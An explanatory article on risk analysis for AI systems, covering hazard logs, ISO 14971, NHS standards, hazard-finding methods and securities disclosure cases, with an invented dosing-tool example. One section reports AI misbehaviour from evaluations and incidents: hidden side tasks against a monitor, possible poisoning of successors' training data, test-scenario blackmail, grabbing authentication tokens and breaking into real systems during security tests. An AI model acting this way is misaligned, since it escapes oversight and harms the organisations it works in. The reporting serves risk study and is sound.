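# Hazards, residual risk and the case for mitigation in the risk analysis of AI systems

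## The steps of a risk analysis and the words it uses

A risk analysis of an AI system is a written account of the ways the system could cause harm, how likely and how serious each harm would be, and what people have done to prevent it. It ends with a judgement on whether the remaining risk is acceptable. According to van Vroonhoven's *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, structured forms of risk analysis came into use after the Second World War, largely because of the growth of aviation and aerospace and concern about nuclear power plants. Makers of medical devices have had an international standard for the whole process, ISO 14971, since 2000.

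The basic definitions in ISO 14971 match those in ISO/IEC Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards in any field. In these documents, "risk analysis" means only the early part of the work, finding the hazards and estimating the risks. In wider use, the phrase covers everything up to and including the final judgement.

### Harm, hazard and risk

Suppose a hospital has an AI tool that reads a patient's record and advises the prescriber on the dose of a blood-thinning drug. The tool occasionally recommends a dose that is too high.

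ISO/IEC define *harm* as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A patient who bleeds after an overdose has suffered harm. AI regulation tends to extend the list to other protected interests, such as fundamental rights in the EU AI Act. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm. In the example, the hazard is the wrong dose on the screen, whether or not anyone acts on it. A *hazardous situation* is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard. The patient is in this situation once the prescriber has accepted the wrong dose and a nurse is about to give the drug. Harm may still not follow, because the nurse may notice the error or the patient may tolerate the dose.

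*Risk* is the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. A *safeguard* is any measure meant to lower a risk (a "risk control measure" or "risk reduction measure" in the standards). *Initial risk* is the risk estimated without the safeguards under discussion, and *residual risk* is what remains with them in place.

People disagree about how to apply these definitions. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device makers, gives an example similar to the dosing one. A software bug makes a program display the wrong medicine, and the patient takes it and goes into allergic shock. The bug, the wrong display and the wrong medicine all fit the definition of a hazard, because each is a potential source of harm. The institute offers two ways to choose between them. A manufacturer can reserve the word for the last link before the hazardous situation (the wrong medicine)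 or for the outwardly visible misbehaviour of the product (the wrong display). Under the second convention, the hazardous situation fits its own definition a little loosely, because the patient is physically exposed to the medicine rather than the display. But this convention puts the hazard where the software meets its user, which is convenient for an advisory tool, and the dosing example follows it. Either convention works as long as everyone on the project keeps to it.

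Some entries are wrong under any convention. One of the institute's examples is "possibility of a burn", which names no hazard because a burn is a harm and "possibility" is a probability.

ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so something safe can still carry considerable risk. The public tends to take "safe" to mean free of all risk, so ISO/IEC advise writers to avoid "safe" and "safety" as adjectives where they can, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

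### The steps in order

ISO/IEC list five steps and ISO 14971 lists six, but the two documents mostly divide the same process at different points. The full process is as follows.

| Step | What it takes in | What it hands on |
|---|---|---|
| State the intended use and foreseeable misuse | The product's purpose, users, patients and setting | The boundary of the analysis |
| Identify hazards | That boundary, and the features of the product that bear on safety | Hazards, each with the events that could lead to a hazardous situation |
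| Estimate risk | Each hazardous situation, and data on similar products | A probability and a severity for each harm |
| Evaluate the risk | The estimate, and an acceptance criterion fixed beforehand | A verdict: acceptable, or in need of safeguards |
| Add safeguards | The risks that failed | Working safeguards, with evidence that they work |
| Estimate what remains | The same situations, now with safeguards | Residual risks |
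| Judge the result | Residual risks, singly and together, and the benefits of use | A decision to release, change or abandon the product |
| Monitor | Reports from use, and news of better alternatives | New hazards and corrected estimates, for the earlier steps |

For the dosing tool, the statement of intended use might specify one drug, adult inpatients and a qualified prescriber who makes the final decision. Foreseeable misuse is use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour, such as a tired doctor accepting every figure unread or a colleague trying the tool on a child. If nobody writes these misuses down, the hazards they create are easy to miss at the next step.

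To identify hazards, an analyst traces the sequences of events that could lead to harm, both in normal operation and when something has failed. The same wrong dose could come from an out-of-date body weight, a misread laboratory unit or an error by the model, and it could cause bruising or a fatal bleed. Van Vroonhoven wants each of these outcomes assessed as a separate risk. An analyst who looks only at the worst case may overlook a milder harm that is common enough to be the larger risk.

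An analyst can estimate the probability of harm as P = P1 × P2, where P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation arises and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm. In an example with invented figures, the hospital uses the tool to recommend 100,000 doses a year. One recommendation in 10,000 ends with a patient receiving an overdose, and one such overdose in 20 causes a serious bleed. Then P = 1/10,000 × 1/20 = 1/200,000 per recommendation, or on average one serious bleed every two years.

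ISO 14971, as reproduced in AAMI's *Medical devices* (2019), requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. Manufacturers put the criteria in the plan at the start so that nobody can fit them to the results later. If the limit for the dosing tool is one serious bleed in twenty years, a rate of one in two years is too high, and the analysis moves on to safeguards.

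ISO/IEC rank safeguards by priority. Changes that make the design itself safer come first, since they are likely to keep working. Guards and protective devices come second, because even good ones can fail or be bypassed. Information for users comes last, because users may not follow it. For the dosing tool, a design change would be to have the tool exclude patients with failing kidneys, for whom the right dose is hardest to find. A protective device would be a limit that blocks any dose above a set maximum. Information would be a line on the screen asking the prescriber to check kidney function.

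Suppose the maker chooses the hard limit. Someone then has to verify that the limit is present in the released software and, separately, that it stops overdoses. If it stops four in five, and the overdoses it misses are as dangerous as before, the expected rate falls to one serious bleed in ten years. That still fails the criterion, so the process repeats. The hospital adds a rule that a pharmacist must confirm each dose before release. If pharmacists catch nine in ten of the overdoses that the limit misses, the rate falls to one in a hundred years, which meets the criterion.

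This is the inner loop of the process, from safeguards back to estimation, but there are others. A safeguard can create a new hazard, which the manufacturer then adds to the hazard list. For example, the hard limit might block a high dose that an unusual patient needs, and that patient might then develop a clot. At the final judgement the manufacturer also looks at the *overall residual risk*, the remaining risk from all hazards taken together, because many small risks can add up to a large one. If the total is too high even when weighed against the benefits, the manufacturer can add safeguards, change the product, narrow its intended use (which sends the work back to the first step) or give up the product.

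Monitoring after release is the longest feedback loop in a risk analysis. The 2019 edition requires manufacturers to collect information actively rather than wait for complaints. A report of an unforeseen hazard reopens the analysis, as does a rival product that does the same job at lower risk.

### What a hazard log entry contains

The *hazard log* is a maintained record of the hazards, their ratings, the safeguards, the evidence, the people responsible and the current status. Even a modest product can have a long log. Medelic, which sells a tool that takes patients' accounts of their symptoms, reports more than 150 hazards in its log and reviews each one quarterly.

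The invented entry below is the hospital's record for the dosing tool, though layouts vary. Its ratings follow the matrix in the *UK Core Hazard Log*, a published log for a British standard on exchanging health records. The matrix has five levels of likelihood and five of consequence, and each pairing has a rating from 1 (acceptable, no further action) to 5 (unacceptable).

| Field | What it records | Sample entry |
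|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The potential source of harm | Tool displays too high a dose of a blood thinner |
| Causes | How the hazard could arise | Out-of-date weight; misread laboratory unit; model error |
| Hazardous situation | How a patient meets the hazard | Prescriber accepts the dose; patient is about to receive it |
| Harm | The injury that could follow | Serious bleed, possibly fatal, in one patient |
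| Existing controls | Protections already part of ordinary care | Trained prescriber reads every dose before signing |
| Initial risk | Rating with only those protections | Medium likelihood, Major consequence: 3 |
| Additional safeguards | Measures added because of this hazard | Hard dose limit; pharmacist confirms each dose |
| Evidence | Grounds for believing that they work | Limit blocked 400 of 500 test overdoses; pharmacists caught 45 of the other 100... see audit |
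| Residual risk | Rating with all safeguards in place | Very Low likelihood, Major consequence: 2 |
| Decision | Whether the residual risk is acceptable, and why | Accepted: a second pharmacist would delay treatment for little gain |
| Owner, status and review | Who answers for the entry, and when they look again | Chief pharmacist; open; quarterly audit of overridden doses |

The evidence field in this entry does not support the decision below it. The evidence is that pharmacists catch 45 of 100 overdoses, far fewer than the 90 assumed earlier. At that rate the tool would cause a serious bleed about once in eighteen years, which is more often than the limit of once in twenty years. Pharmacists would have to catch at least 50 of 100 overdoses to meet the limit, and 90 to match the earlier estimate of one bleed in a hundred years.

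The ratings are also coarse. The hard limit alone would cut the risk fivefold and lower the likelihood from Medium to Low, but the rating would stay at 3 because the matrix gives a 3 for both likelihoods when the consequence is Major. A 3 is acceptable only when further reduction is impractical, and a 2 only when further reduction would cost more than it is worth.

Practitioners disagree most about "existing controls" and "initial risk", two columns in the NHS template. Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2025) attributes this to the official guidance, which describes existing controls as measures "currently in place" that will stay in place. On a literal reading, a new safeguard becomes an existing control the day it goes live, so it lowers the initial risk when it should lower the residual risk. Safehand, which trains people in these standards, counts as existing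 only the controls that the clinical setting and the product's intended use already provide, such as professional training and common procedures, and treats all others as additional. The sample entry follows that rule.

Van Vroonhoven, by contrast, discourages estimating a device's theoretical risk without the safeguards that are always part of its design. Under his approach, the maker of the dosing tool would never rate a version without the hard limit, so the log would show a smaller improvement for the same product. A large drop from initial to residual risk may therefore reflect the choice of starting point more than the effect of the safeguards.

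### Who does this for AI

Makers of medical AI carry out risk analysis under ISO 14971, whose scope includes software that is itself a medical device. In England, the National Health Service (NHS) has two further standards for health IT, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy their products. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* explains that the manufacturer analyses its product and passes on the findings, and the hospital or practice then assesses its own configuration and use of the product. The manufacturer and the deploying organisation must each appoint a clinical safety officer, a senior clinician with current professional registration. In the dosing example, the hard limit would come from the manufacturer's log and the pharmacist's check from the hospital's.

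The NHS already applies this pair of standards to generative AI. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* covers tools that listen to a consultation and draft the notes. It tells adopters to make sure the supplier has completed DCB0129 and to complete the DCB0160 documents themselves, including a hazard log and a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

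The practice is newer outside medicine. Article 9 of the EU AI Act concerns risk management by providers of high-risk systems. Some developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems), including Anthropic, publish risk reports.

### The review of the NHS standards

The two NHS standards date from 2009 and their current versions from 2018, before generative AI reached the clinic. NHS England began a review in December 2024, and Digital Health's *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review* (2024) listed the clinical risks of AI among the reasons. The review included 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers, clinical safety officers and other experts between January and July 2025. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, all the groups said AI governance was missing, but they wanted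 the standards to stay mandatory and found no existing alternative.

A public consultation followed, from 29 June to 11 September 2026. Its one question specifically about AI was whether the implementation guidance should extend to AI-enabled technology. That question was in the optional third part of the questionnaire, while NHS England expected changes to the specifications to come from answers to the second part. Respondents could propose AI requirements in the second part, under a general question about what was missing, but the layout suggests AI may get new guidance sooner than new binding requirements.

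NHS bodies must currently "have regard to" the standards. Amendments to the underlying law, in force since July 2025 and February 2026, allow future versions to require compliance and to bind IT suppliers as well.

Stronger duties may not solve the problem Flashman (2026) describes in *My submission to the national review of clinical risk management standards*. Flashman, chief digital officer of the organisation Patient Safety Learning, thinks the standards are the right instrument but in practice have become just paperwork for procurement. He wants clinical safety officers to have more time, authority and protection, and he wants incident data from digital systems to feed into national learning.

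NHS England has promised a report on the responses, with a proposed approach to the revision. It appears not to have published one by early December 2026, and the 2018 versions remain current.

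## What a recorded hazard claims and what it does not

The hospital's log entry for the dosing tool lists the hazard as "Tool displays too high a dose of a blood thinner". A reader may take this to mean that the tool can do this, probably will, or already has. Those are separate claims, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

### Five statements that look alike

The table uses the dosing example from above. The test on 1,000 records and the accident in March are further inventions.

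| Kind of statement | Example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility: harm can come about by this route | An out-of-date weight can lead the tool to display too high a dose, and the patient can bleed | Proof that the route is closed, for instance because the tool never uses body weight |
| Initial estimate: the harm has probability *p* without the safeguards | One serious bleed in two years | Counts from a ward that used the tool before the safeguards existed |
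| Residual estimate: the harm has probability *q* with the safeguards | One serious bleed in about eighteen years | An audit that finds more overdoses reaching patients than the estimate allows |
| Test finding: the behaviour appeared in a test | The tool recommended too high a dose for 3 of 1,000 test records | A mistake in the test, or a failure to repeat the result |
| Event: the harm has happened | A patient bled on 4 March after an overdose from the tool | Records showing that the dose was right or that the bleed had another cause |

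Anyone who records a hazard in the log is claiming that it could cause harm. The risk ratings estimate how likely and how severe that harm would be, and the evidence field usually holds test findings. The sample entry has no field for actual events, so it doesn't show whether the tool has ever harmed a patient, and the lack of a recorded event is not evidence that none has occurred.

Both estimates are conditional, and quoting either without its condition can mislead. One bleed in two years overstates the present danger ninefold. If one bleed in eighteen years is treated as a property of the tool, it understates the danger for a hospital without a pharmacist's check, where the estimate is one in ten years.

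The initial estimate is hard to check once the safeguards are running, because nobody can then observe the tool without them. However, the number of doses the hard limit blocks provides some evidence. At 100,000 recommendations a year and one overdose in 10,000, the limit should block about eight overdoses a year. If it blocks eighty doses, either the initial estimate was far too low or the limit is stopping correct doses. The residual estimate can also be checked early, by counting the overdoses that reach patients. Two overdoses a year should get past the limit, and pharmacists who catch 45 in 100 should miss 1.1 of them. If the estimate were right, an auditor would find five or more in only about one year in 180, so five in one year would be strong evidence against it, even if none of the five patients bled.

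"Possible" means more in a hazard log than in ordinary use, where almost anything is possible. It means the author has judged the route to harm credible enough to assess. The author must then rate it, name an owner and give a reason for accepting the risk that remains. Others can check that reason against the evidence, as with the pharmacists' catch rate in the sample entry.

### What 150 small risks add up to

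Suppose a log lists 150 hazards, about as many as Medelic reports for its symptom tool, and each independently has a 1% chance of causing harm in a given year. Any single hazard will very probably cause no harm that year, but the expected number that do is 150 × 0.01 = 1.5. The chance that none does is 0.99^150, or about 22%, so the chance that at least one does is about 78%. The most likely number is one (34%), and the chance of three or more is 19%.

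A manager who accepts every entry because "we don't expect this to happen" is therefore right about each entry on its own but wrong to expect a year without harm. When a hazard rated at 1% does cause harm, somebody will say that the rating was a mistake. It may have been, but we should expect one such harm a year even if every rating in the log is correct.

The expected number of harms is 1.5 whether or not the hazards are independent, but the 78% chance of any harm in the year assumes that they are. If the 150 hazards fell into fifteen groups of ten, and all ten in a group always caused harm together because they shared a cause, that chance would drop to 14%, but the harms would come ten at a time. In AI systems many hazards do share a cause, such as a single faulty model update, so independence is assumed here only to simplify the arithmetic.

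The same numbers also apply to the opposite complaint, that a hazard which never happened should not have been listed. Suppose an analyst rates a hazard at 1% a year, and a critic calls this alarmist and puts it at 0.01%. A year without the hazard has a 99% chance if the analyst is right and a 99.99% chance if the critic is, so it barely favours either. A year without any of the log's 150 hazards is more informative. It has a 22% chance if the analyst's rating is right for every entry and a 98.5% chance if the critic's is. That favours the critic by more than four to one, and a second such year would raise this to about twenty to one. A clean record can therefore show that a log's ratings are too high overall long before it shows much about any one entry. Even then, it is evidence about the probabilities, and the routes to harm may all still be real.

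### How the press read a sabotage report

The risk reports of frontier developers contain every kind of statement in the table, often within a few pages of one another. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, published in February 2026, covers Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic uses "sabotage" to mean a model using its access to an organisation's systems, without a human directing the harm, in ways that raise the risk of a later catastrophe. The report excludes cases in which people intend the harm. Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible".

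That rating is an estimate of residual risk, made with the company's monitoring and security in place. Anthropic lists eight possible routes to catastrophe alongside it, one of which is that Claude could poison the training data of its successors. Anthropic also calls serious harm "highly plausible" if organisations routinely let models do the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight. That condition did not hold at the time. According to the company, no critical part of its safety research commonly ran on Claude without frequent human participation and review.

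The test findings are the easiest part to misuse. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which researchers tell a model to complete a hidden side task while appearing to do something else, Claude succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning. Because Claude was instructed to deceive, the chance of real sabotage is its success rate multiplied by the chance that it tries. If it tried in one task in a million (an invented figure), and real tasks were as hard to subvert as the test, it would succeed in about one task in 5.6 million.

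Most of the attention went to another finding, that in evaluations where Claude operated a computer through its screen, it sometimes knowingly supported efforts toward chemical weapons "in small ways". NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* opens with a summary saying that the AI "assisted in chemical weapon development". The article later quotes Anthropic's sentence, including the word "evaluations", but anyone who read only the summary would think it described a real incident, and nobody had reported one. The article then says that an older model, Claude Opus 4, resorted to blackmail in 84% of the runs of one test scenario. The subheading for this part, "Claude Blackmails Engineer", gives no indication that the engineer was a character in a set of fictional emails.

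Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* correctly says "could" in its headline, but the headline is about misuse by criminals, which the report's risk rating does not cover. The body of the article explains the rating's scope correctly, though it gives the rating as "low, but not negligible", omitting the "very" before "low". A hurried reader could still combine the headline with the rating and conclude that Anthropic considers the danger from criminals low.

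Anthropic is partly to blame. It reproduced a list of findings from an earlier document, and the list mixes misuse with sabotage and tests with real use. For example, one item is that the model aggressively acquired authentication tokens (digital keys to other systems) during internal pilot use. This happened during real work, but the item includes no resulting harm.

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, has long seen its hazard classifications mistaken for measures of risk. It classes substances by the strength of the evidence that they can cause cancer, not by how much cancer they cause. In 2015 it put processed meat in Group 1, which also includes tobacco smoke and asbestos, and some newspapers reported that bacon was as dangerous as cigarettes. The World Health Organization responded with estimates that diets high in processed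 meat cause about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide, while smoking causes about a million, roughly thirty times as many.

### What is missing from the record

A hazard is commonly missing from a log because the author ruled the subject out of scope, as Anthropic did with misuse, or because nobody thought of it. Neither reason implies that the risk is low, but people tend to treat a missing rating as zero. The Johner Institute finds that manufacturers often overlook the harm a product does by failing at its job, such as showing a laboratory value late. The dosing tool's log might have ten entries on wrong doses and none on treatment delayed because the tool is down.

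Anthropic allows for this kind of gap in its rating. The company knows of no way to rule out new forms of misbehaviour in untested situations, and it assumes that there are rare ones it has not found. Readers of any log can reasonably ask whether its author made a similar allowance.

### When a test turns into an event

It is not always obvious at the time whether something is a test. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during security exercises. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the models were playing "capture the flag", a standard hacking exercise, and a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the exercise connected to the internet.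 Anthropic found the incidents, which had been recorded as test results, by reviewing more than 141,000 evaluation runs.

The company then rebuilt one of the three situations as a simulation and tested newer models in it. They took harmful actions substantially less often than the original model had, though still at rates that Anthropic calls concerning. In every case the models had first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the company is cautious about applying the result to the real world. A model that breaks into a system it correctly believes to be fake may or may not break into a real one. An entry that reports both should therefore record the simulation result as a test finding, separate from the July incidents, which actually happened.

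After July, it would have been true but misleading for Anthropic to write that its models "could" reach real systems during an evaluation.

### "Could" in the securities cases

Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States must publish a list of risk factors, the things that might hurt an investor. For some years, American courts have heard lawsuits from shareholders who say a company warned that something could happen when it already had.

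In re Alphabet (2021) concerned Google+, a social network run by Alphabet's subsidiary Google. In March 2018, staff discovered that a software bug had exposed users' private data to outside developers for about three years. Alphabet said in its next two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed from the existing ones, which warned that such failures could damage the business. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, allowed the shareholders' suit to proceed. It held that warning of a risk as something that has yet to happen can mislead a reasonable investor if it has already happened.

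The same court went further in In re Facebook (2023). Facebook had warned investors that improper access to users' data could harm its business. *Facebook v. Amalgamated Bank* (Coyne, 2025) describes the question as whether the company plausibly misled them by not disclosing a past incident it knew about, in which the consultancy Cambridge Analytica improperly obtained the data of millions of users. Facebook argued that the warning concerned harm to the business, which had not yet occurred. The Ninth Circuit held that presenting the misuse of data as hypothetical could mislead investors even while its effect on the business was unknown.

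Facebook appealed. The question presented in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Facebook, Inc. v. Amalgamated Bank* (2024) follows the company's account of how the appeals courts disagree. On that account, the Sixth Circuit never requires companies to disclose past instances of a risk, while six other circuits require it if the company knows that the event will harm the business. Facebook called the Ninth Circuit the outlier. The justices heard the case on 6 November 2024 and dismissed it sixteen days later in a one-sentence order. Mann, in *Justices dismiss Facebook-Cambridge Analytica data breach dispute*, stresses that they did not rule on the merits. The Ninth Circuit's decision therefore stands, and BCLP's *U.S. Supreme Court Changes Its Mind, Will Not Decide Facebook Dispute* (2024) notes that the plaintiffs can pursue their complaint. Neither case has established that the warnings were fraudulent.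 The Ninth Circuit decided only that the shareholders' allegations, if true, could support a claim.

The Ninth Circuit's approach is clearly the better one for a hazard log, because the log's readers are deciding how much protection patients or the public need, and mentioning a past event takes one line. Facebook's position has some merit for investor disclosures. A risk factor is about the future, and few investors would assume that a large company that warns of data misuse has never suffered any. Requiring companies to list every past instance could also overwhelm readers with trivial details.

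### Anthropic's risk factors

Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026, and its filing is a useful comparison because the company has both kinds of document. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages in SpaceX's.

Much of the quoted wording avoids the problem in the Facebook case by separating what has happened from what may happen. Anthropic told investors that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a similar sentence, in which criminals "have already conducted" major cyberattacks with AI while misuse in biology "could" do greater harm.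 Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the filing attributes the break-ins during testing to four models, one more than the July disclosure, and that one model took over an administrator's account and read an individual's personal information.

Describing a hazard as something that has already happened can also mislead. According to Mills, the filing discloses that AI models "have shown" behaviour resembling blackmail. The blackmail by Claude Opus 4 that NDTV described took place in a constructed scenario, and omitting that setting makes a test finding sound like a crime.

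The filing is vaguer about the largest risk. The passage that ABC News quotes begins "Concerns have been raised" and says that advanced AI could, without proper safeguards, pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that existential risk appears only briefly and in the passive voice, and he thinks the company is playing the danger down. The passive matters because, strictly, Anthropic asserts only that some people are concerned, which would be false only if nobody were. In a hazard log, the author would have to state whether they themselves consider the route credible, and then rate it.

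The filing also differs from a hazard log in that it covers harm to shareholders. Ortutay quotes a passage on how a serious incident at any AI company could hurt Anthropic's business even if Anthropic's own models had done nothing. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the public gets little from the filing and proposes a second prospectus for everyone else. The length of the filing is a poor guide to the danger. A company can be sued over a risk it left out and seldom loses anything by including one, so the list will grow even if the risks don't.

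### Does writing a hazard down create evidence against its author?

The Alphabet case shows why lawyers worry about candid records. In an internal memo about the bug, Google's legal and policy staff had warned that disclosing it would attract regulators and unwelcome comparisons with Facebook. The court relied on that memo when it found that senior managers plausibly knew what they were leaving out.

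In a negligence case, the injured person generally has to show that the defendant knew or should have known of the danger. A hazard log entry dated before the injury could also serve as proof that the defendant knew. In the United States, proof that a company knew of a danger and consciously disregarded it can also lead to punitive damages. With hindsight, jurors who see one entry out of 150 after the harm has occurred may find it hard to believe that 1% was ever an honest estimate.

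Part of the reply is that manufacturers are also responsible for hazards they should have known about. A manufacturer that failed to record an obvious hazard cannot plead ignorance if a competent analyst would have found it, and it must also explain the poor analysis. Makers of medical devices have little choice anyway, because regulators expect to see the file. Under the EU's 2024 product liability directive, courts must presume that a product was defective if the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to.

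A good entry can also help the defence by showing that the organisation saw the danger, chose safeguards and had reasons for stopping where it did. The sample entry for the dosing tool would hurt the defence, because a claimant's lawyer could quote "pharmacists caught 45 of the other 100" followed by "Accepted". The damage would come from a decision that the evidence did not support, and deleting the hazard from the record would leave patients exposed to the same tool.

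These replies do not fully remove the worry. Where no rule requires a log, a candid company gives claimants material that a less careful competitor never created. American law offers partial protection. A federal rule of evidence generally prevents claimants from using repairs made after an accident to prove fault, though it does not cover an analysis written beforehand. A 2005 statute protects certain safety reports that hospitals send to approved patient safety organisations. Companies can also route an analysis through their lawyers in the hope of keeping it privileged, but this may make the record harder to get for the people who most need it, such as engineers and outside reviewers.

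The more common response is probably to keep the entry but reword it, so that "the tool overdosed two patients" becomes "outputs may be suboptimal". The entry still proves that somebody knew of a problem, but it is too vague for anyone to act on.

### Wording an entry

A hazard entry should describe how the harm could happen and who would be hurt, in enough detail that evidence could count against it. It should use "can" or "could" for a possibility, and if it gives a probability, it should also state the safeguards in place and the unit (such as per recommendation or per year). If the behaviour has appeared in a test, the entry should identify the test, and if it has happened in use, the entry should give the date and the outcome. If the author knows of neither, they should record where and when they looked, because "no known cases" means little if nobody searched.

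The Johner Institute cautions that a "faulty final inspection" is usually the failure of a safeguard rather than a hazard. By the same reasoning, a pharmacist's failure to catch an overdose should be recorded as evidence about how well that safeguard works. The institute also recommends a consistent level of detail. It describes files in which the same hazard appears as "toxic materials" in one place and "botulinum toxin" in another, and it advises splitting a hazard only when the parts cause different harms or need different measures.

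The three entries below are invented, as are the details in their repairs.

| Bad entry | What is wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| "AI may produce inaccurate outputs." | True of every AI system. It names no route and no victim, so no evidence could count against it. | "If the recorded weight is out of date, the tool can display too high a dose. A patient who receives it may bleed. No known cases in incident reports from release to 1 December 2026." |
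| "Model assists with chemical weapons." | A test finding in the form of an event. | "In a computer-use evaluation before release, the model gave minor help with 4 of 200 requests about chemical weapons. A real user could obtain such help. A search of misuse reports to 1 December 2026 found no real case." |
| "Overdoses could reach patients." | Two already have. | "Two overdoses reached patients in March 2026. Neither patient bled. The cause was a misread laboratory unit, which the current version can still misread." |

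## Finding the hazards of an AI system

Even a well-worded hazard log is of limited use if it omits serious hazards, and which hazards people find depends partly on how they look. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) describes an example from a London service for patients on warfarin, a blood thinner. Two teams analysed the same diagram of the service's tasks, each using a different method. One team asked whether patients understood their treatment, which earlier work at the service had identified as a central safety issue, but set the question aside because it did not fit the method. The team's list included only one related entry, about understanding a new dose. Both teams largely missed another known problem, poor communication with family doctors, because the diagram covered only tasks under the service's own control.

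### Working upward from failures

*Failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA) is probably the best-known method in healthcare. The analyst works upward from the parts of a system, listing the ways each part could fail, what could cause each failure and what the effects would be. The parts of the dosing tool include the lookup of body weight, the code that reads laboratory units, the model, the screen and the hard limit. Anyone who goes through them will soon find the three causes in the sample log entry: an out-of-date weight, a misread unit and a model error. FMEA is a dependable way to find this kind of hazard because nobody has to imagine an accident first.

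Now suppose that on Monday the tool recommends the right dose for a patient with healthy kidneys. The prescriber signs it as a standing order, the pharmacist confirms it, and the nurses give it every day. On Thursday the patient's kidneys begin to fail. The body now clears the drug more slowly, so the same dose is too high, and on Saturday the patient bleeds. The software worked and the staff followed the hospital's procedures, but they kept using a recommendation that was no longer correct. An analyst who only asks how each part could fail has no reason to record this hazard.

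In practice the distinction is less clear, because many teams apply FMEA to the steps of a process, including the human ones. If "recalculate the dose after each blood test" were a step, the analyst could ask what happens when somebody skips it. But this hospital's process has no such step, so it is not on the list of things that could fail.

Other methods start from the harm and work back to its causes. In *fault tree analysis*, the analyst takes an unwanted outcome, such as an overdose reaching a patient, and identifies the combinations of events that could produce it. This reveals accidents that happen only when two things go wrong together, but the events in the tree are usually failures too. Analysts often combine the two approaches. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* covers 11 studies that used fault trees, and nine of them also used FMEA.

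### STPA, step by step

*System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed in the late 2000s, also starts from the harm. According to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), the theory behind it treats accidents as a problem of control rather than failure. The analyst therefore looks for actions that are unsafe in the circumstances in which they occur, whether or not anything has broken. The invented analysis below applies STPA to the dosing tool.

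The analyst first names the *losses*, the outcomes that the people concerned find unacceptable. For the dosing tool, two are enough: a patient has a serious bleed or a clot. The analyst then identifies the system states that could lead to those losses. In this case, a patient is due to receive either more of the drug than is safe or less than they need. STPA users call these states "hazards", but they are closer to what ISO calls hazardous situations, so they belong in the "hazardous situation" field of a hazard log.

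The analyst then draws the *control structure*, a diagram of who directs what and what information comes back. The tool recommends a dose to the prescriber, the prescriber orders it, the pharmacist confirms or rejects the order, and the nurse gives the drug. Blood results go into the patient's record, which the tool reads whenever a prescriber opens the record. The diagram can also include the managers who set staffing levels and the supplier who updates the model. It already shows a gap, because no arrow takes a new kidney result to the pharmacist.

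Each instruction or decision in the diagram is a *control action*, and the analyst checks whether each one could be unsafe in any of four ways. The table shows this check for one action, the pharmacist's confirmation of an order.

| How the action could be unsafe | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it | The pharmacist does not confirm a correct order, and the patient misses a dose |
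| Somebody takes it when they should not | The pharmacist confirms an order for too high a dose |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The pharmacist confirms the order before the morning's blood result arrives |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The confirmation stays in force after the patient's kidneys begin to fail |

The bottom row describes what leads to the Saturday bleed. The analyst finds this row by asking how long a confirmation lasts, without assuming that anything failed.

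Finally, the analyst works out *causal scenarios*, the reasons an unsafe control action might occur. For example, the pharmacist may believe the tool recalculates every dose daily, the kidney result may go only to the ward doctor, or managers may have cut the time for reviewing old orders. The analyst also looks for cases where the right action has no effect, such as when the pharmacist cancels the order but the nurses are working from a printed chart. Each scenario suggests a safeguard, such as making every standing order lapse when kidney function drops below a set level.

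*Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) applies this kind of analysis to an AI tool that suggests diagnoses to clinicians and explains its reasoning. Starting from four losses, five hazards and five control actions, it identifies 12 unsafe control actions and 22 causal scenarios. In one scenario, the tool gives a technically correct explanation that does not match how the clinician thinks about the case, and the clinician misreads it.

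The causes that STPA finds depend on how the analyst sets the scope, although *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) reports a common view that it covers all the causes that older methods find, and more. Hagiwara and colleagues left out data quality and algorithm faults to concentrate on how clinicians and the tool interact. This was reasonable, but a hospital that relied on their analysis alone would miss the hazards of a badly trained model.

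### Mylius's trial on frontier AI

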